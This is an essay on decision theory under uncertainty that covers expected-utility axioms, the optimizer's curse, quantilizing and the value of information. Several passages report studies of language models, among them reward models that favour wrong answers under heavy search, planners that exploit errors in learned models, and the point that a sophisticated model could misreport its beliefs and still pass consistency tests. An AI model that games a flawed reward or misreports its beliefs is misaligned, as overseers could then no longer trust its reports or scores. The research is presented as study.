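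p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

Above this threshold the agent should act, and below it the agent should hold back.

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 27-year-old student who has passed none of nine courses. Offering academic support costs 100 if the student would have stayed anyway, and failing to offer it costs 1,000 if the student drops out. The college should therefore offer support when the risk of dropping out is above 100 / 1,100, or about 9.1%. At a 20% risk, offering support has an expected cost of 80 and holding back has one of 200. At a 5% risk, the expected costs are 95 and 50, so the college should hold back. A college that follows this rule will often support students who didn't need it, since among students at the threshold, ten would have stayed for every one who would have left.

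The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. The formula also gives the 90% threshold for the last step of the tiger problem, where the alternative to opening a door is to listen and lose one point. Opening the wrong door is 99 points worse than listening, and opening the right one is 11 points better, so the threshold is 99 / 110.

### The argument for the rule

An agent that faces many similar decisions will usually do best in the long run by maximising its average result. This is a good reason for a college with thousands of students to maximise the average, but it is less convincing for a choice that someone makes only once. A more general argument, which also covers single choices, has five premises about the agent's preferences. The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The fifth is that the probability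 the agent assigns to an event does not depend on what the agent stands to gain, and the value it places on an outcome does not depend on which event brings that outcome about.

If the agent knows the probabilities, the first four premises are enough to establish the expected-utility rule. Savage's theorem uses similar premises, plus the fifth and some technical ones, to derive the agent's probabilities as well. Anyone who thinks a reasonable agent may break the rule must therefore reject at least one premise. The conclusion applies only to utilities measured by choices between gambles, so it doesn't imply that an agent should maximise its average amount of money or years of life.

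### Completeness and transitivity

The usual objection to completeness is that people can't compare some values, such as literacy and longer lives. One reply is that a person does have a ranking but doesn't know what it is. They can then treat the ranking as another uncertain fact, give each possible ranking a probability and maximise expected utility.

Others give up completeness and represent the agent by a set of utility functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes several rules for such an agent. The philosopher Isaac Levi would allow any option that at least one of the functions ranks first. The economist Robert Aumann would allow any option unless every function ranks the same alternative above it. Suppose there are two functions, and one ranks a museum above a park and the park above a cinema, while the other ranks them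 in the opposite order. Levi's rule excludes the park, because neither function ranks it first, but Aumann's allows it. Both rules still use expected utilities, but they may leave the agent with several permissible options.

The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and starts with A. They should be willing to trade A for C, then C for B, and then pay a little to trade B for A. They end up with A again, but less money. A person who expected all three offers might refuse the first, so defenders of the argument try to design sequences of offers that also work against people who plan ahead. Gustafsson (2022) argues that money pumps can defend every axiom of expected utility theory.

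The philosopher Larry Temkin challenges transitivity by arguing that different comparisons may bring out different features. A buyer might compare cars A and B by speed, B and C by safety, and A and C by beauty, and so prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The philosopher John Broome replies that a fully described car's desirability should not depend on which car it is compared with. If the comparison changes what the buyer gets, the description of the option should include that change.

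### Independence and attitudes to risk

The economist Maurice Allais published the standard counterexample to independence in 1953. One version uses a lottery with 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Near-certain million | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| 11% chance | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
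| 10% chance | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Most people prefer the certain million to the near-certain one, but prefer the 10% chance of $5 million to the 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both preferences. If $0 has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.1 × u($5 million), while the second implies the opposite. The two pairs of lotteries differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay. Within each pair, those tickets pay the same whichever lottery the person chooses, so by independence they should not affect the choice.

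In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Buchak defends such preferences as rational. Her rule, risk-weighted expected utility, starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the value of each possible improvement multiplied by r(p), where *p* is the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², which gives less weight to unlikely improvements. Suppose $1 million is worth 1, $5 million is worth 2 and nothing is worth 0. The certain million then scores 1, while a 99% chance of at least $1 million, including a 10% chance of $5 million, scores 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901. A 10% chance of $5 million scores 0.1² × 2 = 0.02, and an 11% chance of $1 million scores 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121. This person would therefore choose the certain million in the first pair and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second,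 as Allais described.

A second reason for a separate risk function is that expected utility theory can represent caution only by making each extra unit of a good worth less than the last. Suppose two people would both rather have one cup of coffee than toss a coin for two cups or none. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it just as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. Expected utility theory has to give both the same utility function. Representing caution this way also leads to strange results when the stakes are high. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that if an expected-utility maximiser would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 however rich they were, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount.

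Defenders of independence often reply that Allais's table leaves out regret. A person who turns down a certain million and wins nothing may regret it, which makes that $0 worse than the other $0 outcomes. Once the table includes the regret, the preferences no longer break the axiom. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the same reply could excuse any violation of the theory, so defenders need to limit which differences between outcomes count.

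A money pump is a more direct reply. Suppose Buchak's cautious person holds the lottery with the near-certain million and pays a small fee to exchange it for the certain million. They then learn whether their ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, the lottery now offers a 10/11 chance of $5 million, which scores (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, while the certain million still scores 1, so they pay again to switch back. If their ticket is higher than eleven, they win $1 million either way. In every case they end up with the prize they would have won without trading, minus one or two fees. Someone who foresaw the second exchange would not pay for the first, so how serious the objection is depends on how such a person should plan.

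Giving up independence also makes planning harder. The formula for the value of a policy tree evaluates each branch separately and averages the results. With risk weighting, the value of one branch can depend on what happens in the others, so the agent can no longer find the best response to one report without considering the reports it didn't hear. The philosopher Rachael Briggs raises a similar objection, that risk-weighted maximisers lose a useful way to simplify their decisions. Buchak maintains that neither this objection nor the others she answers show that such people are irrational.

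### Continuity and tiny chances of vast outcomes

Continuity implies that no outcome is so bad that an agent should refuse every gamble that might lead to it. If the chance is small enough, even a modest gain justifies the risk. Most people who say they wouldn't risk their lives for $10 at any odds would still cross a street to pick up a $10 note they had dropped, which slightly increases their chance of being killed by a car.

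Some philosophers still reject continuity for catastrophes such as extreme climate change. Paul Bartha and C. Tyler DesRoches defend a theory in which avoiding catastrophe takes priority over any ordinary gain. H. Orri Stefánsson objects that such a theory is too sensitive to trivial differences. Nearly every policy carries some risk of catastrophe, so a difference of one in a billion in that risk could outweigh any ordinary benefit.

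Very good outcomes also cause problems. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player receives 2ⁿ if this happens on toss *n*. The expected payment is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 and so on, which is infinite because every term is 1. If the payments are in money, the player's expected utility can still be finite, because each extra dollar may be worth less to them than the last. But if the payments are in units of utility, the expected utility is infinite. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance to play is then better than any finite prize, which is implausible and violates continuity.

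One solution is to put an upper limit on utility. If nothing can be worth more than 1,000 units, a one-in-a-trillion chance adds at most a billionth of a unit. But an agent whose prospects are already close to the limit would hardly care about further improvements, even enormous ones. Another solution, which goes back to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, is to treat very small probabilities as zero. This makes choices depend on how the agent groups events. If it ignores any risk below one in 10,000, it will count a one-in-1,000 risk of a fatal accident, but not if it lists the same risk as twenty different accidents with a chance of one in 20,000 each.

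### Keeping belief apart from desire

According to Savage's version of the fifth premise, the size of a prize should not affect which event a person bets on. Someone who would rather bet on rain than on a coin landing heads when the prize is £10 should also prefer to bet on rain when the prize is £1,000. Otherwise, an observer could not tell from the person's bets which event they think is more likely.

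Daniel Ellsberg's urn challenges the idea that people's choices reflect a single set of probabilities. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather win $100 if a randomly drawn ball is red than if it is black, which suggests they give black a probability below one third. But most would also rather win if the ball is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow, which suggests they give black a probability above one third. These choices violate Savage's counterpart of independence, because both options in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow.

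One explanation is that people treat the probability of black as a range, from zero to two thirds, and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility. If winning is worth 1, betting on red scores ⅓ and betting on black scores 0, while betting on black or yellow scores ⅔ and betting on red or yellow scores ⅓. The same rule can decide the student's case if the college knows only that the risk of dropping out is between 5% and 20%. Offering support has an expected cost of at most 95, compared with at most 200 for holding back, so the college should offer support. This rule is very pessimistic because it considers only the worst case, so some theorists use a weighted average of the worst and best cases instead.

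Defenders of the standard rule can reply that there is no reason to think black more likely than yellow, so each should have a probability of one third. A person who accepts this will be indifferent between the two options in each pair. Reasoning by symmetry works well for an urn, but not for everything. In an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to see what evidence could justify an exact probability that the next item will be toothpaste. However, a common objection to using a range of probabilities instead is that agents who do so can become inconsistent over time.

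### Do language models act on what they believe?

An agent that meets the fifth premise should give an event the same probability whatever is at stake, and then use both the probability and the stakes to decide what to do. Researchers can test this in language models by presenting the same case many times in separate conversations.

The strongest language models' probability judgements and decisions are fairly consistent with a single degree of belief. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026), Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, the models answered 16 prompts, each requesting either a probability judgement or a decision.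 Smolin and Wilder inferred a single degree of belief from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

Some of the decision prompts described the same problem in different ways. For example, a bet that wins two points or loses one has the same 33% threshold as a decision in which a false negative is twice as bad as a false positive. GPT-5.6 Terra applied nearly the same threshold to equivalent problems. Weaker models often needed to be more confident before acting when the decision was presented as a bet. For the best models, the probability they gave when asked directly had over 90% of the predictive power of the belief inferred from all the other answers.

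However, a belief may depend on the conversation as much as on the model. In tests of Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, Smolin and Wilder found that about half of the variation in a model's stated probability for the same case depended on the reasoning it had just written. They claim only that beliefs help predict what models do, and they tested only single decisions about yes-or-no questions.

A model's stated probabilities can predict its decisions well and still omit information that affects those decisions. Suppose a model gives two patients the same 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses only one of them. If the patients it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than others with the same stated probability, its decisions contain information that its probabilities don't. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, February 2026) tested GPT-5 with minimal and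 with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical diagnosis tasks, and found this pattern in all 16 combinations of model and task.

For most of the models, the decisions contained little information about the diagnosis that the stated probabilities lacked. Using the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 5% to 6% for the others. For DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average reduction was not clearly different from zero. The researchers also checked whether the probabilities changed when the prompt said that they would be scored for accuracy. The probabilities from GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed about as much as they did when the same prompt was repeated, while Llama 4 Scout's changed much more. These tests make no assumptions about a model's preferences, but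 Yamin and colleagues note that a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

Small models do much worse, even when the prompt states the penalty for each kind of error. In October, Yamin, Horvitz and colleagues tested three Gemma 4 models and three Qwen3.5 models, the largest with 12 billion parameters. They combined 200 cases, including the student's, with five pairs of penalties and eight ways of describing the decision, and ran each combination twice, for a total of 16,000 decision prompts. When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same answer. Adding the penalties to the prompt also shifted the probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation. Reasoning step by step reduced contradictory decisions to between 5% and 8%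 for the three most capable models, but it didn't reliably keep their probabilities stable.

Yamin and colleagues then trained each model to keep the probability it had given before seeing any costs, and to choose the action that followed from that probability. Training on short answers reduced both problems in every model, including on subjects that were not in the training data. It worked less well on unfamiliar kinds of payoff, where 16% to 43% of decisions were still wrong. Training on written-out calculations brought the error below 2% for the three most capable models on familiar descriptions. But on unfamiliar payoffs, three of the six models did worse after this training than they had with step-by-step reasoning and no training. They had apparently learned how to do the calculation better than when and how to apply it.

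The same researchers also removed one or both costs from some prompts and added irrelevant details, such as how long the support would take. If either cost is missing, there is no threshold, so the model should give a probability and say what is missing. Untrained models that answered directly correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. After training on short answers, five of the six models were right at least 93% of the time. But the training measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a model could pass every test and still be badly wrong about which students will drop out.

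A model may also contain the information it needs to choose well and not use it. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B as they moved around a five-by-five grid, seeing only neighbouring cells and remembering those they had already seen. The researchers trained a probe, a simple formula that reads information from a network's internal activity, to identify the best next move given what the model had seen so far. Qwen2.5-7B chose a worse move although the probe could find the best one in 58.3% of the positions examined, compared with 37.5% for GPT-OSS-20B and 34.2% for Qwen2.5-32B. In less than 2% of positions, the model chose a good move and the probe was wrong. In a simulated online shop, the models chose a worse product page in about 40% to 44% of the cases examined, although a probe identified the better one.

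A successful probe doesn't prove that a model compares moves the way the probe does, because the probe might combine facts about the grid that the model never combines. Luo and colleagues point out that their probe still worked when the best route was a detour around an obstacle, which a simple measure of distance would miss. They also changed the models' internal activity directly, but pushing it in the direction the probe reads had little consistent effect on the models' choices. Changes based on how the activity normally varies with the value of the options worked better, and raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on 100 test grids from 14% to 30%. Some of the improvement may have come from another part of the system, which replaced moves into known obstacles with the legal move that the probe rated highest.

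## Choosing by estimates that contain errors

An agent that follows the expected-utility rule usually has only an estimate of each policy's value. Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that the agent's estimate for the policy it picks will on average be too high, even if none of its estimates is biased.

### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose that several options are all worth 0, and that the agent's estimate of each contains a random error, which follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest one usually has a positive error. If the agent picks the option with the highest estimate, it will overestimate that option's value by an average of 0.85 with three options, 1.54 with ten and 3.24 with 1,000.

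The effect is smaller when the options clearly differ, because the option with the highest estimate is then often the best one. Smith and Winkler's correction to their paper (2007) gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. The chosen option's estimate is too high by 0.54 on average if the values are 1 apart, and by 0.21 if they are 2 apart. With the wider spacing, the agent picks the best option 92% of the time.

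When all the estimates are equally reliable, an agent can do no better than choose the option with the highest estimate, but it should expect the result to be worse than estimated. This matters when the agent is deciding how much to pay or whether to act at all. If some estimates are less reliable than others, the option with the highest estimate may be the wrong choice.

### Shrinking estimates towards a prior

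Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior belief about what such options are usually worth. If true values follow a bell curve with mean *m* and variance *v*, and the estimate's error has variance *e*, the corrected value is

(e × m + v × estimate) / (e + v)

Let *m* be 0 and *v* be 1. Option A has an estimate of 3 and an error variance of 4, so its corrected value is 3 / 5 = 0.6. Option B has an estimate of 1.5 and an error variance of 0.25, so its corrected value is 1.5 / 1.25 = 1.2. The agent should choose B.

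If the prior is right, this removes the whole bias. Suppose that the true values of ten options and the errors in their estimates both have a variance of 1. The highest estimate averages 2.18. The formula halves this to 1.09, which is the average true value of the chosen option. The agent doesn't need a further allowance for having compared ten options. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) proves that this holds when each option has its own true value drawn from the prior, as when a company tests many different changes to its product. It doesn't hold if the company tests one change many times and counts only the favourable results.

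A wrong prior leaves some of the bias in place. If all ten options are worth 0, the same formula only halves the winner's estimate, from 1.54 to 0.77. Mudd and colleagues at Meta therefore estimate the spread of true values from past experiments. A bell curve can also be the wrong shape for the prior. Halving every estimate turns a 10 into a 5, even if the option is a real breakthrough. The method used by Mudd and colleagues shrinks extreme estimates less and would turn the 10 into about 9.6, but it would do the same to a 10 that came from a faulty measurement.

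### Searching over policies

An agent choosing a policy may compare a very large number of options. Even the three-step tiger problem has 2,187 policy trees, because each tree has seven places for an action and there are three possible actions. Many of these trees share branches, so their errors are not independent and the bias is smaller than it would be if they were, but most real problems allow far more policies.

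The estimated value of a policy can be wrong because of the forecast or because of the utilities. Let P̂ and Û be the agent's probabilities and utilities, and P and U the correct ones. Summing over courses of events, the total error is

Σ P̂Û − Σ PU = Σ (P̂ − P)Û + Σ P(Û − U)

The term with P̂ − P is the forecast error, which comes from misjudging where the policy leads. The term with Û − U is the utility error, which comes from misjudging how desirable the outcomes are. A forecast error can surprise the agent once it acts, but with a utility error everything may go as the agent predicted, so it has no reason to suspect a mistake.

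An agent that chooses the policy with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose forecast and utility errors both raise the estimate, and these errors tend to be larger when it compares more policies. Suppose again that true values and errors both have a variance of 1, and that forecasts and utilities each contribute half of the error variance. With ten policies, the chosen policy's estimate is too high by 1.09 on average, about 0.54 from each source. With 1,000 policies, it is too high by 2.29, about 1.15 from each. The chosen policy's average true value also rises from 1.09 to 2.29, so comparing more policies is still worthwhile.

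Whether this continues depends on how common extreme errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analyse scores that are the sum of a true value and an independent error. If extreme errors are rare enough and true values have no upper limit, options keep getting better as their scores rise. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme true values, the options with the highest scores are no better on average than options chosen without looking at the scores. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which are networks trained to score a language model's answers. Both seemed to have few extreme errors, but the researchers doubt that the errors are independent of the true values.

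More data does not always help. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example that can be retold as a story about a drug. The drug's benefit rises steadily to 100 at 90% of the maximum dose, then falls to zero at the maximum. A researcher with unlimited data on every dose fits a straight line through zero. The line predicts a benefit of 95 at the maximum dose, which makes that dose look best, although its true benefit is zero. Fitting a new line to fresh data would give the same answer and would not expose the mistake.

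Bastani and colleagues also simulated assigning refugees to 43 places in the United States, with no assignment able to change the expected employment rate. They trained models on 33,000 past cases and used them to place 1,000 new refugees. The models predicted that employment would rise by around 60%. An unbiased check counts only the refugees who had been randomly sent where the policy recommends, giving more weight to the less likely placements. But with 43 places, so few refugees matched that the results were too noisy to be useful.

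### Experiments with a learned model and a learned reward

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how a longer search exploits forecast errors. In their main test, an agent had to get from one room to another through a door, and its planner used a learned model to predict where each sequence of movements would lead. In every round, the planner sampled 300 sequences, kept the 30 predicted to end closest to the goal, and sampled the next 300 near those. On each of 148 problems, Tian and colleagues carried out the current plan after every round.

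The plans succeeded 56% of the time after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the model predicted increasingly good results. On average, 85% of the predicted difference between two candidate plans was real after 10 rounds, but only 44% was real after 20. Much of the problem came from wrong position labels in the training data, which made the model predict that each movement would take the agent only half as far as it really did. With corrected labels, the success rate after 30 rounds was 82%.

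Longer searches were sometimes less harmful. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, but in the other six it failed on at most 8%. Sampling 900 sequences per round instead of 300 made no significant difference in the room task. Replanning also helped, and with only ten rounds per search, the agent solved 88% of the problems by its second plan.

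Errors in a learned reward can have a similar effect. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small language model write up to 512 answers to each question and used a reward model to pick one. The answers were already written, so nothing had to be forecast and any mistake in choosing came from the scores. On school mathematics problems, accuracy rose to a peak of 79.3% as the number of answers grew, then fell to 71.5% at 512. On BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. In one case, the reward model gave a top score to a long, neatly numbered solution that halved the wrong quantity.

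The simplest response is to search less. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as the number of answers grows. This makes the best number of answers easy to find, but only with examples whose true reward is known. Stopping early also gives up whatever a longer search could have found with better estimates. In the room task, stopping early could not raise success above 56%.

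### Six rules and a frozen lake

Suppose a delivery robot can choose from 1,000 routes. Of these, 900 are worth 5 and 99 are worth 10, and the robot estimates all of them correctly. The last route crosses a frozen lake. The robot estimates that it is worth 20, but the ice will break, so it is really worth −100. Choosing a route at random is worth about 5.4 on average.

| Rule | Average true value if it works | Average true value if it fails |
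|---|---|---|
| Take the highest estimate | – | −100 |
| Shrink the estimates | 10, if the robot knows that its estimate for the lake is unreliable | −100, if it shrinks every estimate by the same proportion |
| Subtract a penalty for uncertainty | 10, if its models disagree about the lake | −100, if they all make the same mistake |
| Assume the worst model in a set | 10, if at least one model predicts that the ice will break | −100, if none does |
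| Satisfice | 8.9, if it accepts any route that looks better than 8 | −100, if it accepts only routes that look better than 15 |
| Quantilize | 8.9, if it picks at random from the top 10% | −1, if it picks from the top 1% |

Shrinkage, penalties and worst-case choice can keep the robot off the lake completely, but only if it has some reason to distrust that estimate. Satisficing and quantilizing don't require such a reason, but they leave some chance that the robot will cross the lake.

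**Shrinkage.** If the robot shrinks every estimate halfway toward a prior mean of 5, the lake's estimate falls to 12.5 and those of the good routes fall to 7.5, so the robot still crosses the lake. If it gives the lake's estimate a weight of only 10%, that estimate falls to 6.5 and the robot takes a good route. But it would also miss a safe shortcut that was really worth 20.

**Penalties for uncertainty.** The robot could train five models and subtract twice the standard deviation of their estimates. If this deviation is 8 for the lake and 1 for a good route, the lake scores 4 and the route scores 8. But if all five models treat ice as solid ground, their estimates for the lake will be similar and the penalty will be small. In the room task, penalising disagreement among five models raised success after 30 rounds from 39% to 61%. Tian and colleagues reached 76% by using a network to infer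 the agent's movements from the predicted positions, and penalising plans whose movements differed from those inferred.

Yu and colleagues instead penalised answers that were unusual for the reward model. With 512 answers to choose from, this raised accuracy on the mathematics problems from 71.5% to 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard it raised accuracy from 1.7% to 11.0%, but ignoring the reward and choosing the least unusual answer reached 22.1%. Such penalties also lower the scores of answers that are unusual because they are very good.

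**Worst-case choice.** Here the robot judges each route by the lowest value that any of its models predicts, as a cautious bettor would with Ellsberg's urn. A single model that predicts a disaster on the lake rules out that route, however improbable the model is. But if another model predicts that every road is icy and every route is worth −1, the robot will stay at home, which is worth 0. Bastani and colleagues point out that this approach also relies on the strong assumption that the set contains the right kind of model.

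**Satisficing.** Simon's alternative to maximising is to look for an option that is good enough. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) gives the standard rule, which is to take the first option found that exceeds a chosen level. If the robot checks routes in random order and accepts any above 8, it has a 1% chance of choosing the lake, because 100 routes qualify. It also misses any better route it would have found later. With a level of 15, it will keep searching until it finds the lake.

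Satisficing doesn't remove the optimizer's curse either. If every option is truly worth 0 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the first estimate above 1 will average 1.53, almost the same as the highest of ten estimates. Another objection is that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since that could be an acceptable way to reach its target.

**Quantilizing.** Jessica Taylor's quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how often people take each one. It ranks the actions by estimated utility and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, keeping their relative probabilities. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If each action *a* has some hidden harm c(a), which is never negative, then

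expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the research institute where Taylor worked, gives the example that picking from the top 10% has at most ten times the expected loss of following the base distribution. If the robot's base distribution is to choose a route at random, its expected loss from the lake is 100 / 1,000 = 0.1. Picking from the top 10% raises this to 1, and from the top 1% to 10.

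A smaller *q* always looks better by the robot's own estimates. The top 10% of routes have an average estimate of 10.1 and a true average of 8.9, while the top 1% have an average estimate of 11 and a true average of −1. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that lowering *q* can seem to improve performance until the agent suddenly fails. It also raises the question of where a trustworthy base distribution would come from. If the robot copies the routes that people take, and nobody has ever crossed the lake, the robot will never cross it, but it will also never discover a new route.

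The bound also applies to each decision separately, so the risk accumulates over repeated decisions. Over 100 deliveries, a robot that picks from the top 10% each time has a 63% chance of choosing the lake at least once, compared with about 10% for one that picks at random.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extends Taylor's proof that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the stated utility may be far too high but can be too low only by a limited amount. If it may be far too low but can be too high only by a limited amount, either imitating people or maximising the stated utility gives a better guarantee. Carey also found that quantilizers did better than agents trained to maximise a flawed reward in all three simulated tasks tested. They did substantially better than imitating people at making a one-legged robot hop, but somewhat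 worse at driving a car up a hill and playing pinball.

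## Acting in order to learn

A robot that is unsure whether the ice on a lake will hold can test it before choosing a route. Suppose a safe route is worth 10, while crossing the lake is worth 20 if the ice holds and −100 if it breaks. If the robot is 90% sure that the ice will hold, crossing has an expected utility of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8, so without a test it should take the safe route. With a test that is always right, it would cross 90% of the time and take the safe route otherwise, for an expected utility of 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 = 19. That is 9 more than it would get without the test, so the robot should test the ice if doing so reduces its utility by less than 9.

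### The value of information

The value of information is the expected utility of the best choice after observing, less the expected utility of the best choice now:

VOI = Σ P(o) maxₐ EU(a | o) − maxₐ EU(a)

The sum covers every possible observation *o*, and EU(a | o) is the expected utility of action *a* once the agent has observed *o*.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never has a negative value, and that its value is positive unless one action is best whatever the agent observes. An agent that observes before acting can choose a different action for each possible observation, while an agent that acts now must choose a single action to cover them all. The agent that observes first can still choose that same action every time if nothing else is better. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to taxation. A government that chooses the best tax rates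 for each American state separately will raise at least as much total income as one that chooses the best single set of rates for the whole country.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey had already proved the result in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note that became widely available only decades after his death. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another early version in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. The theorem holds on average, so a particular report may still mislead the agent.

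### When free information does harm

Good's proof assumes that observing doesn't change the agent's options. This assumption can fail when other people see the information too. Suppose a painting on sale for £100 is equally likely to be worth £300 or nothing. Buying it now gains the buyer £50 on average. A free private valuation raises this to £100, because the buyer can refuse a worthless painting. But if the seller also sees the valuation, and raises the price to £300 when the painting is worth that much, the buyer gains nothing either way and would have done better on average to buy without a valuation.

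The information must not change how much the agent values the outcomes, either. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the example of a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography because of the suspense. A free plot summary would spoil the novel, so the reader would choose the biography and enjoy it less than the unspoiled novel. Observing must also not affect the relevant events. An agent that is 97% sure where the tiger is expects 6.7 points from opening the other door. If listening again would startle the tiger into moving to a random door, the agent would do better not to listen, even if there were no penalty for listening.

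According to Wheeler, the traditional reply to such cases is that the information was never free, because it had a hidden downside. This reply works for the painting, the novel and the startled tiger, but other exceptions come from the agent's own reasoning.

For example, the agent must be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Suppose an agent thinks two possibilities are equally likely, has one action left and can hear a free report that is 85% accurate. It thinks there is a 10% chance that it will treat the report as certain and open a door, which loses 6.5 points on average. Otherwise it will listen, which loses 1 point. The expected utility is therefore −1.55 if it accepts the report and −1 if it refuses. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* argues that refusing free information can be rational in such cases, even for an agent that would have updated correctly.

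The agent must also be able to tell which observation it has made. Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock with no markings and one hand that can point in 60 directions. Somebody who glances at it when the hand is at 52 can tell only that it is at 51, 52 or 53. Two of those numbers are odd, so a bet that costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if the number is odd now looks attractive, but it loses. A glance is misleading in this way at every position, so it is better not to look and not to bet. Some philosophers reject this description, because a person who knew exactly what their evidence was could work out that the hand must be at 52. Ahmed and Salow reply that Good's theorem is hardly a platitude if it depends on such a disputed question about perception.

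Finally, the agent must maximise expected utility. Buchak's cautious person would rather not learn whether their ticket is one of the first eleven before choosing between the certain million and the near-certain lottery. If they learned that it was, they would switch to the lottery, as in the money pump, so learning first amounts to choosing the option they like less. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (2019) that if this kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can be too. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem also fails under plausible rules for agents with ranges of probabilities. Defenders of expected utility count these results against the alternatives, but Neth points out that an expected-utility maximiser may also refuse free evidence if it doubts that it will update correctly.

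### Why one report can be worth nothing

Even when Good's premises hold, an agent that considers only the next observation can judge a useful source of evidence to be worthless. Suppose an agent at the tiger's doors starts from even odds and will hear some free reports before taking its one remaining action.

| Free reports | Value of the last step | Gain from the latest report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | – |
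| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.72 | 5.72 |
| 3 | 5.42 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 7.61 | 2.19 |

One report leaves the agent too unsure to open a door, so it still listens and the report is worth nothing. Two reports let it open a door if they agree, which is worth 4.72. (This is the 2.72-point policy from the three-step problem, without the two points spent on listening first.)

Now suppose each report lowers the agent's score by one point, while waiting instead of acting leaves the score unchanged. An agent that evaluates one report at a time will find that the next one loses a point and gains nothing, so it will wait forever, like the planner that considers only fixed plans.

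The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz observed in 1984 that a small amount of information may have no value because it leaves the same action best. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, replies that this depends on how one measures information and which kind the agent gets. Suppose a different report is silent 61% of the time and otherwise always right. It reduces the agent's entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, by the same average amount as the 85% report, but it raises the value of the last step from −1 to about 3.3. Whitmeyer proves that if the agent always gets the most useful information of a given amount, even a small amount has value. Most agents can't choose their evidence so freely; the agent at the doors, for example, can only listen.

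### Looking and doing in one calculation

A policy over belief states avoids the mistake because it accounts for how the agent can use a belief later. With two actions left, an agent that has received one report can expect 3.72 points from the best policy, while an agent still at even odds can expect −2. The first report is therefore worth 5.72 points, although it would not justify opening a door by itself.

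The agent doesn't need a separate rule for gathering evidence. It values every action by adding the immediate reward to the discounted average value of the beliefs that might follow:

Q(b, a) = ρ(b, a) + γ Σ P(o | a, b) V(bₒ)

Here bₒ is the belief after observing *o*, and V is the value of the best policy from that belief with the remaining steps. Listening has a small negative reward but leads to more useful beliefs. Opening a door brings a large reward or penalty and returns the agent's belief to even odds.

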